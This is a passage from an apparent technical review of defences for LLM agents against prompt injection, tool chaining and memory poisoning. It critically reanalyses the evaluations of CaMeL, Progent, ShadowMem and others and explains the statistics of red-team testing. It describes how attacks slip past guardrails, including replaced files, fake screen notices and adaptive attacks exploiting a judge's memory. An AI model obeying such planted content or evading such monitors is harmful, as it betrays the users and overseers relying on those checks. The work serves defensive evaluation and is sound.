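Some attacks succeed without breaking any rule. When Garby and colleagues tested their own agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A data-flow rule could stop this only by preventing the agent from using the file, which would also block the legitimate payment.

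Garby and colleagues also sorted the banking attacks by difficulty. Of the 144 combinations of user task and attack, 97 required an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. A system can generally stop these by planning before it reads untrusted data, so about two-thirds of a perfect score on this test is little evidence of how well the labels and rules work.

An attacker can also influence which part of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model prepares for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice the agent has to close. A fake notice can then lead the agent to click on an advertisement using only steps already in the plan. Data-flow rules are hard to write for such agents because the same click could close a window or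 delete a file.

Objective drifting can work in a similar way. In the earlier shopping example, the planted descriptions could sway the quarantined model, and the agent would then make the purchase the user authorised but choose the promoted brand. Memory poisoning is easier to contain in principle, but only if the untrusted label stays with the false memory when the agent saves it and when it retrieves it in a later session.

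*CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL evaluates its policies at each tool call and has no language for stating rules about a whole run. A limit on an agent's total spending would be such a rule. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily be extended to check the history of a run, but the policies they describe concern only the current call.

### The June 2026 evaluation

Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs in June 2026. All seven restrict harmful actions, but they differ in other ways:

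| System | Basis of the restriction | Is the check fixed code? | Protection against leaks | Works with an existing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | Separate models for planning and reading | Yes | Partial | No |
| CaMeL | Origin of data and permitted readers | Yes | Yes | No |
| FIDES | Integrity and confidentiality labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Progent | List of permitted tool calls | Yes, but a model writes the list | Partial | Yes |
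| Conseca | Policy written for each task | Yes | Partial | No |
| RTBAS | Labels and screening | Partly, a model helps to screen | Yes | Partly |
| FORGE | Formal logic rules | Yes | Partial | Yes |

The classification relies on developers' reports about their own systems. It shows that a fixed check may enforce a policy that a model wrote, in which case an attacker can try to influence that policy.

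Narisetty and colleagues argue that near-perfect results for these systems come mostly from tests with fixed attacks. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its policy checks on, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them manually and concluded that none had succeeded. The fields they labelled untrusted included every one that AgentDojo's attacks target. Their test therefore checks whether the rules work with suitable labels, but not whether a developer would choose those labels without knowing where the attacks were.

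Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent with an attack designed for it. Both the agent and the part of Progent that writes the permissions ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used eight user tasks and every available attack goal from each of three AgentDojo environments, and ran everything three times. The attacker knew how Progent worked and planted text meant to make it widen the agent's permissions, but used a single handwritten template and didn't revise it after each failure.

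| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate about sixfold, a large effect but much smaller than the fortyfold reduction its developers reported with a different model. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the attacks failed there even without it.

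The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, but this may be due more to the attack itself than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to get the attack past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack did only slightly better, a difference of about four successes in 216 trials.

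The researchers claim in the abstract that all these defences have been validated only on fixed attacks, but they acknowledge in the paper that Progent's developers ran adaptive tests and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. The new results fall within that range. The evaluation has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. The researchers present the results as preliminary and say stronger attacks, including ones that use only permitted actions, should be tested next.

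### The cost in completed tasks

Fixed rules often block legitimate work too. The table shows the percentage of legitimate tasks completed with and without the rules.

| System and test | Without the rules | With the rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, all AgentDojo environments, GPT-4o | 84.3 | 50.0 | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo under attack, o3 | 84 | 77 | CaMeL's developers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues |
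| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 37.5 | Garby and colleagues |
| Progent, three AgentDojo environments under attack, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2 | 27.1 | Narisetty and colleagues |

The FIDES figures are simple averages over four environments, with an ordinary agent as the baseline. The baseline in the banking test is CaMeL with its data policies switched off, so 66.7% already includes any loss from planning in advance. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both used the stronger model o1, but the policy checks were switched off in that comparison.

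More capable models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks for groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Neither figure includes the effect of data policies, which the researchers left out. For agents that operate a screen, Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

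These designs also require more computing. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL uses nearly three times as much text as an ordinary agent, and that runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

### Do fixed rules cover enough?

Supporters of fixed rules stress the danger of repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. They accept detectors and safety training as useful extra layers, but not as a guarantee. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only one of nine defences, a check in application code, prevented every leak when facing a persistent automated attacker. That study was about secrets in a model's replies, which are easier to check for than harmful actions.

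The opposing view is that reliable rules can still be of little use. The evidence comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of longer tasks mentioned earlier. It has 60 tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance, such as a purchase that turns out to require a code sent by email. CaMeL let no attack through, but it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. With GPT-4o, an agent with no defence completed 53.3% of the tasks. The figure fell to 6.7% with Progent and 30.0% with DRIFT, a more flexible system by *AgentDyn*'s lead researcher.

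Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that training models to resist planted instructions may be more practical. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. This result is good evidence that SecAlign is useful but weak evidence that it is secure, because the benchmark used one fixed attack template, and Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive tests in which the same defence usually failed.

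Much of the disagreement depends on how often agents face tasks that they cannot plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes any task where no single sequence of calls and final response would be right whatever the data contained. Their percentages imply that about 20 of the 97 tasks meet it, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks. Neither count measures how common such tasks are in ordinary office work. AgentDyn includes only tasks that cannot be planned in advance, so CaMeL's score of zero is not an estimate of how it would do in a real office.

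A developer can use different approaches for different actions. Fixed rules could govern payments and messages to outsiders, where a mistake can do serious harm and the permitted recipients are often known in advance, while a guard model checks the rest. The developer could then claim a guarantee for the payments and messages, if the labels and policy were correct, but would still need test results for everything else.

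## What the number and choice of tests can support

When a framework's design does not guarantee coverage, a claim of coverage depends on test results. The number and choice of tests limit how strong that claim can be.

### When every attack fails

Suppose a guardrail stops all 100 attacks in a test. Its true attack success rate, p, may still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

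(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 100 tests produce no successful attack, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, 100 tests would all come up clean less than one time in 20. To claim that at most 1% of attacks succeed, a developer needs about 300 tests without a success, and to claim at most 0.1%, about 3,000. One successful attack raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the 1% claim would then require about 470 tests.

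A claim about every attack family requires more tests per family than a claim about just one. With five families, 300 clean tests of each would support a 1% limit for any one family. But each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the five is wrong could approach 25%. Keeping that combined chance to 5% takes about 460 clean tests per family, or 2,300 in all.

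The bound covers only attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. It also assumes that the developer did not tune the guardrail on those attacks. A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 attacks will eventually reach zero failures, however many other attacks still work.

### Tests that share a task

Cases built from the same few tasks are not independent, because a guardrail that stops one version of a suspicious payment request will probably stop its rewordings too.

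Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a browser test in which professional red teamers developed attacks in 129 web environments. Anthropic made 10 attempts in each environment. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent, but 2.3% if each environment counts as a single test.

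The truth usually lies in between, and the effective sample size estimates where:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the number of attempts, m is the number per environment, and ρ measures how similar the results are within an environment. ρ is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, but Anthropic also ran the attacks without safeguards, and 17.8% of those attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have produced at least one success in 86% of the environments. Attackers succeeded at least once in only 46.5%, so the successes were clustered within environments. Fitting a beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered results, to the 17.8% and 46.5% figures gives a ρ of a little over 0.4. At ρ = 0.4, the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to about 280 independent ones, and the upper bound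 is about 1.1%.

This is a rough estimate, because safeguards may change how successes cluster and Anthropic counts only planted instructions that the model viewed. The red teamers also developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, so the bound doesn't apply to attacks tailored to Opus 4.8.

Large attempt counts can be misleading because many attempts may come from the same environment. An earlier browser test by Anthropic reported about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result, but the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so each result could have come from as few as 22 to 32 environments.

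### One run of an automated attacker

A similar problem affects tests that use an attack program, because everything the program finds in one run may follow from a few early random choices. A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of these choices. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used Go-Explore, a search method that saves promising situations and returns to them later, to look for prompt injections that worked on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. They reported that the choice of seed mattered more than the program's settings.

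Only 10 of the study's 28 runs were designed to compare seeds. These runs used two rules for deciding whether the program had reached a new situation. One rule compared only the names of the tools used, and the other also compared details such as the user's messages. The table shows how many suspicious episodes each run found.

| Rule | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Mean |
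|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| More detail | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The eightfold spread that Bhatt and colleagues attribute to seeds matches the ratio between the two rules at a single seed (16 findings to 2). Across seeds, the more detailed rule produced from 0 to 16 findings, a range with no meaningful ratio. The findings are also unconfirmed alerts, and the researchers estimate that 70% to 90% of alerts in their experiments were false.

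The results still support their warning about single runs. Without seed 42, both rules average exactly 1.75 findings, so the apparent advantage of the more detailed rule comes from one run. A tester who had used only seed 123 would have found nothing with either rule. Most of the study's other comparisons, including one in which changing the program's rewards reduced the findings from 16 to 1, used only seed 42, so their conclusions are weak for the same reason.

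Bhatt and colleagues found that their averages stabilized after three or four seeds, but they checked only one ordering of five seeds and acknowledged that the number may not apply elsewhere. For a guardrail test, it is safer to treat each run as one observation and publish the result for every seed.

### Many attempts against one guardrail

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

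1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 0.1% success rate per attempt has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports similar figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, where attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with one attempt and around 5% to 6% of the time after 100 "adaptive" attempts.

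Rounding may explain the difference between 9.5% and 5% to 6%. "Roughly 0.1%" could mean 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give between 4.9% and 13.9% over 100 independent attempts. But other published results show the same pattern, with differences too large for rounding to explain. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for newer ones. The coding figures below come from Anthropic's system card and refer to models with extended reasoning and safeguards on.

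| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.8, prompt-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, prompt-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.7, coding | 0.43% | 200 | 57.8% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 2.09% | 200 | 98.5% | 37.5% |

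As in CAISI's repeated trials, the most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The Gray Swan test of Opus 4.7 had 19 scenarios. If attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 18, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would have an 85% chance of success in the weak scenario and still no chance in the others, for an average of 4.5%. That average would understate the risk to customers whose work resembled the weak scenario.

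It is also unclear how adaptive those 100 attempts were. According to the system card, Gray Swan selected attacks from an existing pool that had each worked on several models. The people who wrote them had adapted to earlier models, but the card does not describe anyone refining them against Opus 4.7. An attacker who did so could succeed more often than predicted for independent attempts.

A single-attempt rate can also exaggerate a guardrail's benefit. In the coding test of Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the attack success rate by about 70% for one attempt (from 7.03% to 2.09%), but by about 35% over 200 attempts (from 57.5% to 37.5%). Differences between models can shrink in the same way. Without safeguards, a single attempt was three times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7, but over 200 attempts the two models' rates differed by only one scenario out of 40.

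More attempts per case do not make up for having few cases. In a test of agents that operate a computer, the share of cases in which at least one of 200 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded rose from 50.0% to 57.1% when Anthropic switched the safeguards on. The test had only 14 cases, and the whole increase came from one case that went from no successes to one. A 95% confidence interval for 8 cases out of 14 runs from about 29% to 82%, so the test could not have detected even a fairly large benefit from the safeguards.

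Even so, these figures are more informative than what most developers publish. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A guardrail may face far more attacks in use than in testing. If it stops all 900 attacks in a test, the upper bound on its attack success rate is about 0.33%, which would still allow 300 successes in 90,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. It estimates the probability that each query produces a harmful response, rather than recording whether it did so once, either by sampling many responses or by using the probabilities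 the model assigns to particular words.

The most dangerous queries matter most, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that it often follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−α)

The constants c and α come from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Under this law, every tenfold increase in n shrinks −log Q(n) by the same fraction.

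For example, suppose the worst query in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 1% of the time. As powers of ten, these rates are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. Shrinking it by a third again gives about 1.33, or a 4.6% success rate for the worst query in 10,000, and repeating the step gives 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore expect a serious weakness even if no test query had worked more than 1% of the time.

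Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful but imprecise, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. In their main set of misuse experiments, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

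The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. The experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. None involved a separate guardrail or an agent working through a long task. A guardrail tester could still borrow the idea of running each attack many times, because an attack that gets through twice in 100 runs is an early warning that a single run would probably miss.

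### Long runs and rare attacks

False alarms add up over a run in the same way. If they are independent and affect 0.1% of harmless steps, the chance of at least one in a 500-step run is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

To interrupt no more than 5% of such runs, the guardrail would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01% per step. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 independent harmless steps without a false alarm. In practice, false alarms may cluster in certain kinds of work, such as deleting old files. They would then interrupt fewer runs, but they would repeatedly interrupt the people who do that work.

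The share of genuine alarms, already low for *StepShield*'s detector at one rogue run in a thousand, falls further when attacks are rarer. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attack, and the guardrail detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs:

- 100 contain attacks, of which the guardrail detects 95.
- 999,900 are harmless, of which it flags 9,999.
- Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are genuine.

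In a test with 500 attacks and 500 harmless runs, by contrast, the same guardrail would raise 475 genuine alarms and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be genuine. The share of genuine alarms in a balanced test therefore does not show what share reviewers will see in use, unless the developer recalculates it for a realistic attack rate.

Catching every attack would raise the share of the guardrail's alarms that are genuine only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of them to be genuine, the guardrail could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless runs. Adding a second check with the same error rates would raise the share to 47% if the two checks' errors were independent. However, two guard models trained on similar data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

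### What an average conceals

An overall attack success rate depends on how many tests come from each attack family. With all five families weighted equally, attacks in AgentLAB succeeded 53.7% of the time against Gemini-3 and 60.2% against GPT-5.1, both without added guardrails, so Gemini-3 looked safer. If half the tests had been task injections and the other four families had shared the rest equally, the averages would have been 49.7% for Gemini-3 and 45.7% for GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 would have looked safer even though neither model's behavior had changed.

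One model's average can also vary widely with the weights. The average for Claude 4.5 is 28.9% with equal weights, but 18.1% if half the tests are task injections and 45.6% if half are tool-chaining attacks. A developer who sets the weights after seeing the results can choose among these figures.

Averaging over environments causes the same problem. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, but succeeded 78.6% of the time when the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards. Averaging the two rates gives 39.3%, which is far from the result in either setting.

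A mean across attack families is appropriate for estimating losses if its weights match the attacks a customer faces. But an attacker who knows which family works best has no reason to use the others. A claim about every family therefore depends on the rate for the worst one, so developers should report that rate beside the mean.

The worst result also needs a confidence interval, because the highest of several noisy figures tends to be too high. If five families all had a true success rate of 10% and a tester ran 20 independent cases of each, the worst observed rate would average about 18%. More cases per family would shrink this error. Leaving out the worst family would hide real weaknesses as well as chance variation.

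### Techniques that nobody has found yet

All these calculations concern attacks of kinds that testers have already tried. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the successes found so far to estimate how likely the next one is to involve a new technique:

chance that the next success uses a new technique ≈ N₁ / N

N is the total number of successful attacks, and N₁ is the number of techniques that appear exactly once among them.

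Suppose a red team makes 200 successful attacks using 30 techniques, and 12 of those techniques appear only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is 12/200, or 6%. If we pick one of the 200 attacks at random and treat it as the last, its technique would have been new only if none of the other 199 used it, which is true of 12 attacks.

The result depends on what counts as a technique. If every change of wording counts as a new technique, nearly every attack will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. If all the attacks count as "prompt injection", it will be zero. Jain and colleagues' way of counting, for example, would give 100%. Grouping attacks by strategy, as PIPETTE does, is more useful, but testers should decide on the groups before they calculate the estimate.

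A low estimate may also mean only that one attacker has exhausted its own methods. When Bhatt and colleagues ran many copies of their attack program without a guardrail, 20 copies found four types of attack. Running 100 copies brought the total to 54 successful attacks, all of the same four types. A Good-Turing estimate based on those 54 attacks would probably be low, but it would apply only to further runs of the same program against the same agent.

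The formula assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so its estimate does not cover a different attacker. Suppose a second red team, with more experience of agents' long-term memory, makes 40 successful attacks, and 25 of them (62.5%) use techniques that the first team never found. That is about ten times the 6% estimated from the first team's attacks. More attacks by the first team might never have revealed this gap. Testers can check for such gaps by having several teams work separately, then counting how many of each team's successful attacks use techniques that the other teams missed.

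## A framework's own evaluation: ShadowMem examined

ShadowMem is a useful framework to try these checks on. Wang and colleagues designed it to counter "a wide range of long-horizon threats", and their paper is due to appear at CCS, a leading computer-security conference, in November 2026. They also report more than most developers do. They measure utility as well as attack success, test attackers who know about the guardrail, and give enough detail in their appendices for a reader to work out how many cases most of the percentages are based on.

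### How the memory and the judge work

ShadowMem is named after the shadow stack, an older defence for ordinary programs. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to. An attacker who overwrites that address can take control of the program, so a shadow stack keeps a protected second copy, and the computer compares the two before returning. ShadowMem keeps a second record of an agent's run, separate from the agent's own memory and limited to security-relevant facts.

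Before each action, the framework performs two steps:

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

dₜ = J(aₜ | mₜ)

First, a memory manager M reads the old memory, mₜ₋₁, together with the latest action, observation and instruction, sₜ₋₁, and writes a new memory, mₜ. The new memory records what the user seems to want, any security concerns and any resemblance to known attacks. Then a judge J reads the new memory and the proposed action, aₜ, and approves or rejects the action. A rejection ends the run and sends the judge's reason to a person. One small open model, Qwen3-4B, performs both roles, with different instructions for each.

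Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with a shadow stack is limited. A shadow stack can check exactly whether a return address matches its copy, but there is no exact test for malicious intent. The memory can also be wrong, because a language model writes it after reading text that an attacker may control. In the team's published trace of a leaked strategy document, the memory first lists the recipient as a potential partner, then as working for a potential competitor, and finally as working for a competitor. The agent had read nothing that identified his company as a competitor. Blocking the email was the right answer in that test, but the judge did so partly for an invented reason.

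The team trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several outputs for the same step and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The judge earns +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The main reward for a memory, R(mₜ), also depends on later decisions:

R(mₜ) = cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + …

Here, c is 1 if the judge decides correctly at that turn and 0 if it doesn't, and γ sets how much later turns count. Later turns count so that training rewards notes that prove useful later. But for tool chaining, the team set γ to 0.25, so a decision five turns later counts about a thousandth as much as the current one. For prompt injection, they set it to 0, so later decisions don't count. Training therefore does little to reward the memory manager for keeping a fact that matters only much later, even though keeping such facts is the main reason for having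 a memory. When the team gave later decisions almost equal weight, results got worse, which they attribute to noise in training.

### Results against two attacks

The first experiment tested tool chaining by a hostile user. The agent ran on GPT-5.1, and its tasks came from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark about sabotage by agents. An automated attacker planned a series of tool calls, checked that they worked and wrote the user's requests. If the agent resisted, the attacker revised the requests, for up to three rounds. The attacker could see what the agent did but had no information about the guardrail.

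The table compares ShadowMem with simpler versions of itself. The last column shows the extra text each version processed per task, in thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Version | Attack success rate (%) | Benign utility (%) | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| Judge only, untrained | 62.5 | 79.2 | 12.9 |
| Judge only, trained | 16.7 | 77.8 | 12.9 |
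| Memory and judge, untrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Memory and judge, only the judge trained | 12.5 | 88.9 | 6.7 |
| ShadowMem, both trained | 8.3 | 94.4 | 7.0 |

Because the untrained version with a memory rejects everything, the design is of no use without the training.

The second experiment tested prompt injection in AgentDojo's banking and Slack environments, with agents built on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3 and Qwen3. Four of the five attacks used fixed text. The fifth, persistent prompt injection, spread planted text over up to six turns and revised it after a failure. It succeeded 92.9% to 98.2% of the time against unguarded agents, depending on the model, and never against agents using ShadowMem. Benign utility averaged 73.0% with ShadowMem and 74.8% without a guardrail.

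IPIGuard, a rival guardrail, performed nearly as well as ShadowMem. Averaged over the five attacks, its attack success rate was 0.7% to 1.1%, depending on the model, compared with 0.0% to 0.7% for ShadowMem. Its benign utility averaged 69.4%. Wang and colleagues also trained ShadowMem on all five attacks but describe no such training for the rivals. They found no existing defence designed for tool chaining, so for that attack they compared ShadowMem only with versions of itself.

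### The cases behind the percentages

A percentage can be used to work out how many cases a test included, because the number of successes must be a whole number. The tool-chaining results include attack success rates of 4.2%, 8.3%, 12.5%, 16.7%, 20.8% and 25.0%, which match one to six successes out of 24. Wang and colleagues started with 247 attacks and used 206 for training, which should leave 41 for the test, but 24 is the only number of cases up to 41 that can produce a rate of 4.2%. The headline result is therefore almost certainly 2 successful attacks out of 24, and the team does not explain what happened to the other 17 cases.

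With 2 successes in 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true attack success rate runs from about 1% to 27%. The stated split leaves 18 tasks for measuring benign utility, so 94.4% is 17 out of 18, with a 95% interval from about 73% to nearly 100%.

The small numbers also weaken the case for having a memory. The trained judge without one let through 4 attacks and completed 14 legitimate tasks, while ShadowMem let through 2 and completed 17. Chance could easily explain both differences. The memory also cut the amount of text processed by almost half, which is a much clearer difference.

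Wang and colleagues also report that ShadowMem kept the attack success rate at or below 10% for attacks of every length. That analysis must have used cases from outside the main test, because only 89.7% of its shortest attacks on an unguarded agent succeeded, while every attack on the unguarded agent succeeded in the main test. A rate of 89.7% also requires at least 29 cases in that group. If the extra cases came from the training data, the breakdown would make ShadowMem look better than it is.

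The group with the longest attacks covers 6 to 24 turns, and its success rate of 7.1% is consistent with 1 case in 14 or 2 in 28. The average attack lasted 3.43 turns, so few can have come close to 24, and the result is weak evidence about attacks of that length.

To check whether chance affected the results, the team repeated both experiments with 15 random seeds. For tool chaining, they report standard deviations of 1.4 points for attack success rate and 0.5 points for benign utility. These figures measure variation between runs, but not variation from the choice of the 24 test attacks. The utility figure is also too small for 18 tasks, because one extra failure in just one of the 15 runs would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Either the repeats used more tasks or the figure is wrong.

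For prompt injection, nearly all the attack success rates are consistent with 56 cases per attack and model. With no successes in 56 independent cases, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The cases share at most 14 attacker goals. If ShadowMem's success depends mainly on the goal, the test is closer to one with 14 independent cases, and the true rate could be as high as 23%. Combining the three models gives no successes in 168 cases, but these are probably the same tasks and goals used three times.

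Wang and colleagues may also have tuned and tested on some of the same cases. They chose γ by trying several values, and the tool-chaining results they report for those values are again multiples of 1/24. If they used the 24 test cases to choose γ, the 8.3% is probably a little too low.

### What the two experiments leave out

All four developers of AgentLAB also worked on ShadowMem, so the team knew of more attack families than the two it tested. Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning, goal drift and harm that involves no tool call, and they leave coding agents, computer-use agents and groups of agents to future work.

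The two sets of results also come from different guardrails, because the team trained a separate model for each experiment and gave each model different instructions. In the injection experiment, the judge's instructions are to reject an action only if it violates the user's original intent, which does not check for a hostile user. In the tool-chaining experiment, the instructions list kinds of harm to look for, such as data leaks and financial fraud. A company that doesn't know whether its next user is honest needs one guardrail that works in both settings, and the team did not test one.

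The harms listed in the tool-chaining instructions closely match those the attacks were meant to cause. When the team removed the reference to known attack patterns from the memory, the attack success rate rose from 8.3% (2 cases) to 20.8% (5 cases). A harm missing from the list might therefore be more likely to get through.

Two tests in the appendices come closer to measuring breadth. In one, Wang and colleagues trained ShadowMem only on the four fixed attacks, leaving out persistent prompt injection. Persistent injection then succeeded 5.7% of the time, with benign utility of 66.7%. This is good evidence that some of the training carries over to a longer attack, but persistent injection is still prompt injection, not a fully separate attack family.

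In the other test, they trained ShadowMem only on Slack tasks and tested it on banking tasks. Benign utility was 100.0% and the attack success rate was 9.7%. They describe this as on par with the main results, but the average attack success rates in the main results were below 1%.

Neither test involved tool chaining. The training data seems to matter a great deal for that attack. With half as many training examples, the attack success rate was 25.0% and benign utility was 66.7%.

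The choice of models also limits the injection results. The team picked GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3 and Qwen3 because they are relatively easy to hijack. This gives the guardrail plenty of attacks to stop, but a newer model may fail less often and in different ways.

Finally, both experiments measure benign utility only in runs without an attack. A rejection ends the run, so an attacker who plants text in a web page could repeatedly stop an honest user's work. The attack success rate would still be zero if the attacker never achieved the original goal.

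### Attackers who know about the guardrail

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers with increasing access to ShadowMem. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Each row adds to the access in the row above, and in the last two rows a stronger optimiser, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, revises the attacks.

| What the attacker knows or sees | Tool chaining | Persistent prompt injection |
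|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| ShadowMem's design and instructions (combined attack on memory and judge) | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| The judge's reasons for rejecting an action | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| The contents of the memory | 25.0 | 0.0 |

Access to both the judge's reasons and the memory was not enough by itself to raise the attacker's success rate for tool chaining, which stayed at 12.5% with the original, weaker optimiser. The 25.0% result is 6 cases out of 24, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

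Wang and colleagues attribute ShadowMem's failures to users' claims about facts outside the trajectory, which neither the memory manager nor the judge can check. Planted text is easier to catch because the memory still holds the honest user's request.

The injection results are also the best evidence that the memory improves security. Against the combined attack, the trained judge without a memory let through 13 of 56 attacks (23.2%), while ShadowMem let through none. This difference is much too large to be due to chance.

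The researchers also tried an attacker with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For tool chaining, this attack succeeded only 4.2% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack. They explain that the method suited ShadowMem's design badly, because the attacker's text never reached the judge directly. They treat 25.0% as the more representative figure and don't present the lower one as proof that ShadowMem withstands an attacker with complete access.

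Wang and colleagues defend that figure by arguing that even a well-informed attacker with a strong optimiser found no general way past ShadowMem. They add that the successful attacks were barely distinguishable from legitimate work and took a lot of effort, since each needed its own plausible background. The attacks were indeed hard to distinguish, and a person reading the same record might have approved the same actions. The argument about effort is less convincing because a program wrote the backgrounds, and it had the same budget as the simpler attacker.

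The adaptive attackers' budget was also small, and the team tested only one, so the results don't show whether 25.0% is close to the maximum. The team did try more rounds for the ordinary attacks, up to five for tool chaining and eight for injection, and ShadowMem's results barely changed, but those attackers did not adapt to the guardrail. The team suggests replacing parts of the memory and judge with fixed checks, which a persuasive story could not influence.

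### JANUS and TRIAD

Two other recent frameworks have different strengths. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model, VANGUARD, to predict what the agent will do next and then judge the run from both the record so far and the prediction. Training rewards a prediction for matching what happened later and for helping the model reach the right verdict.

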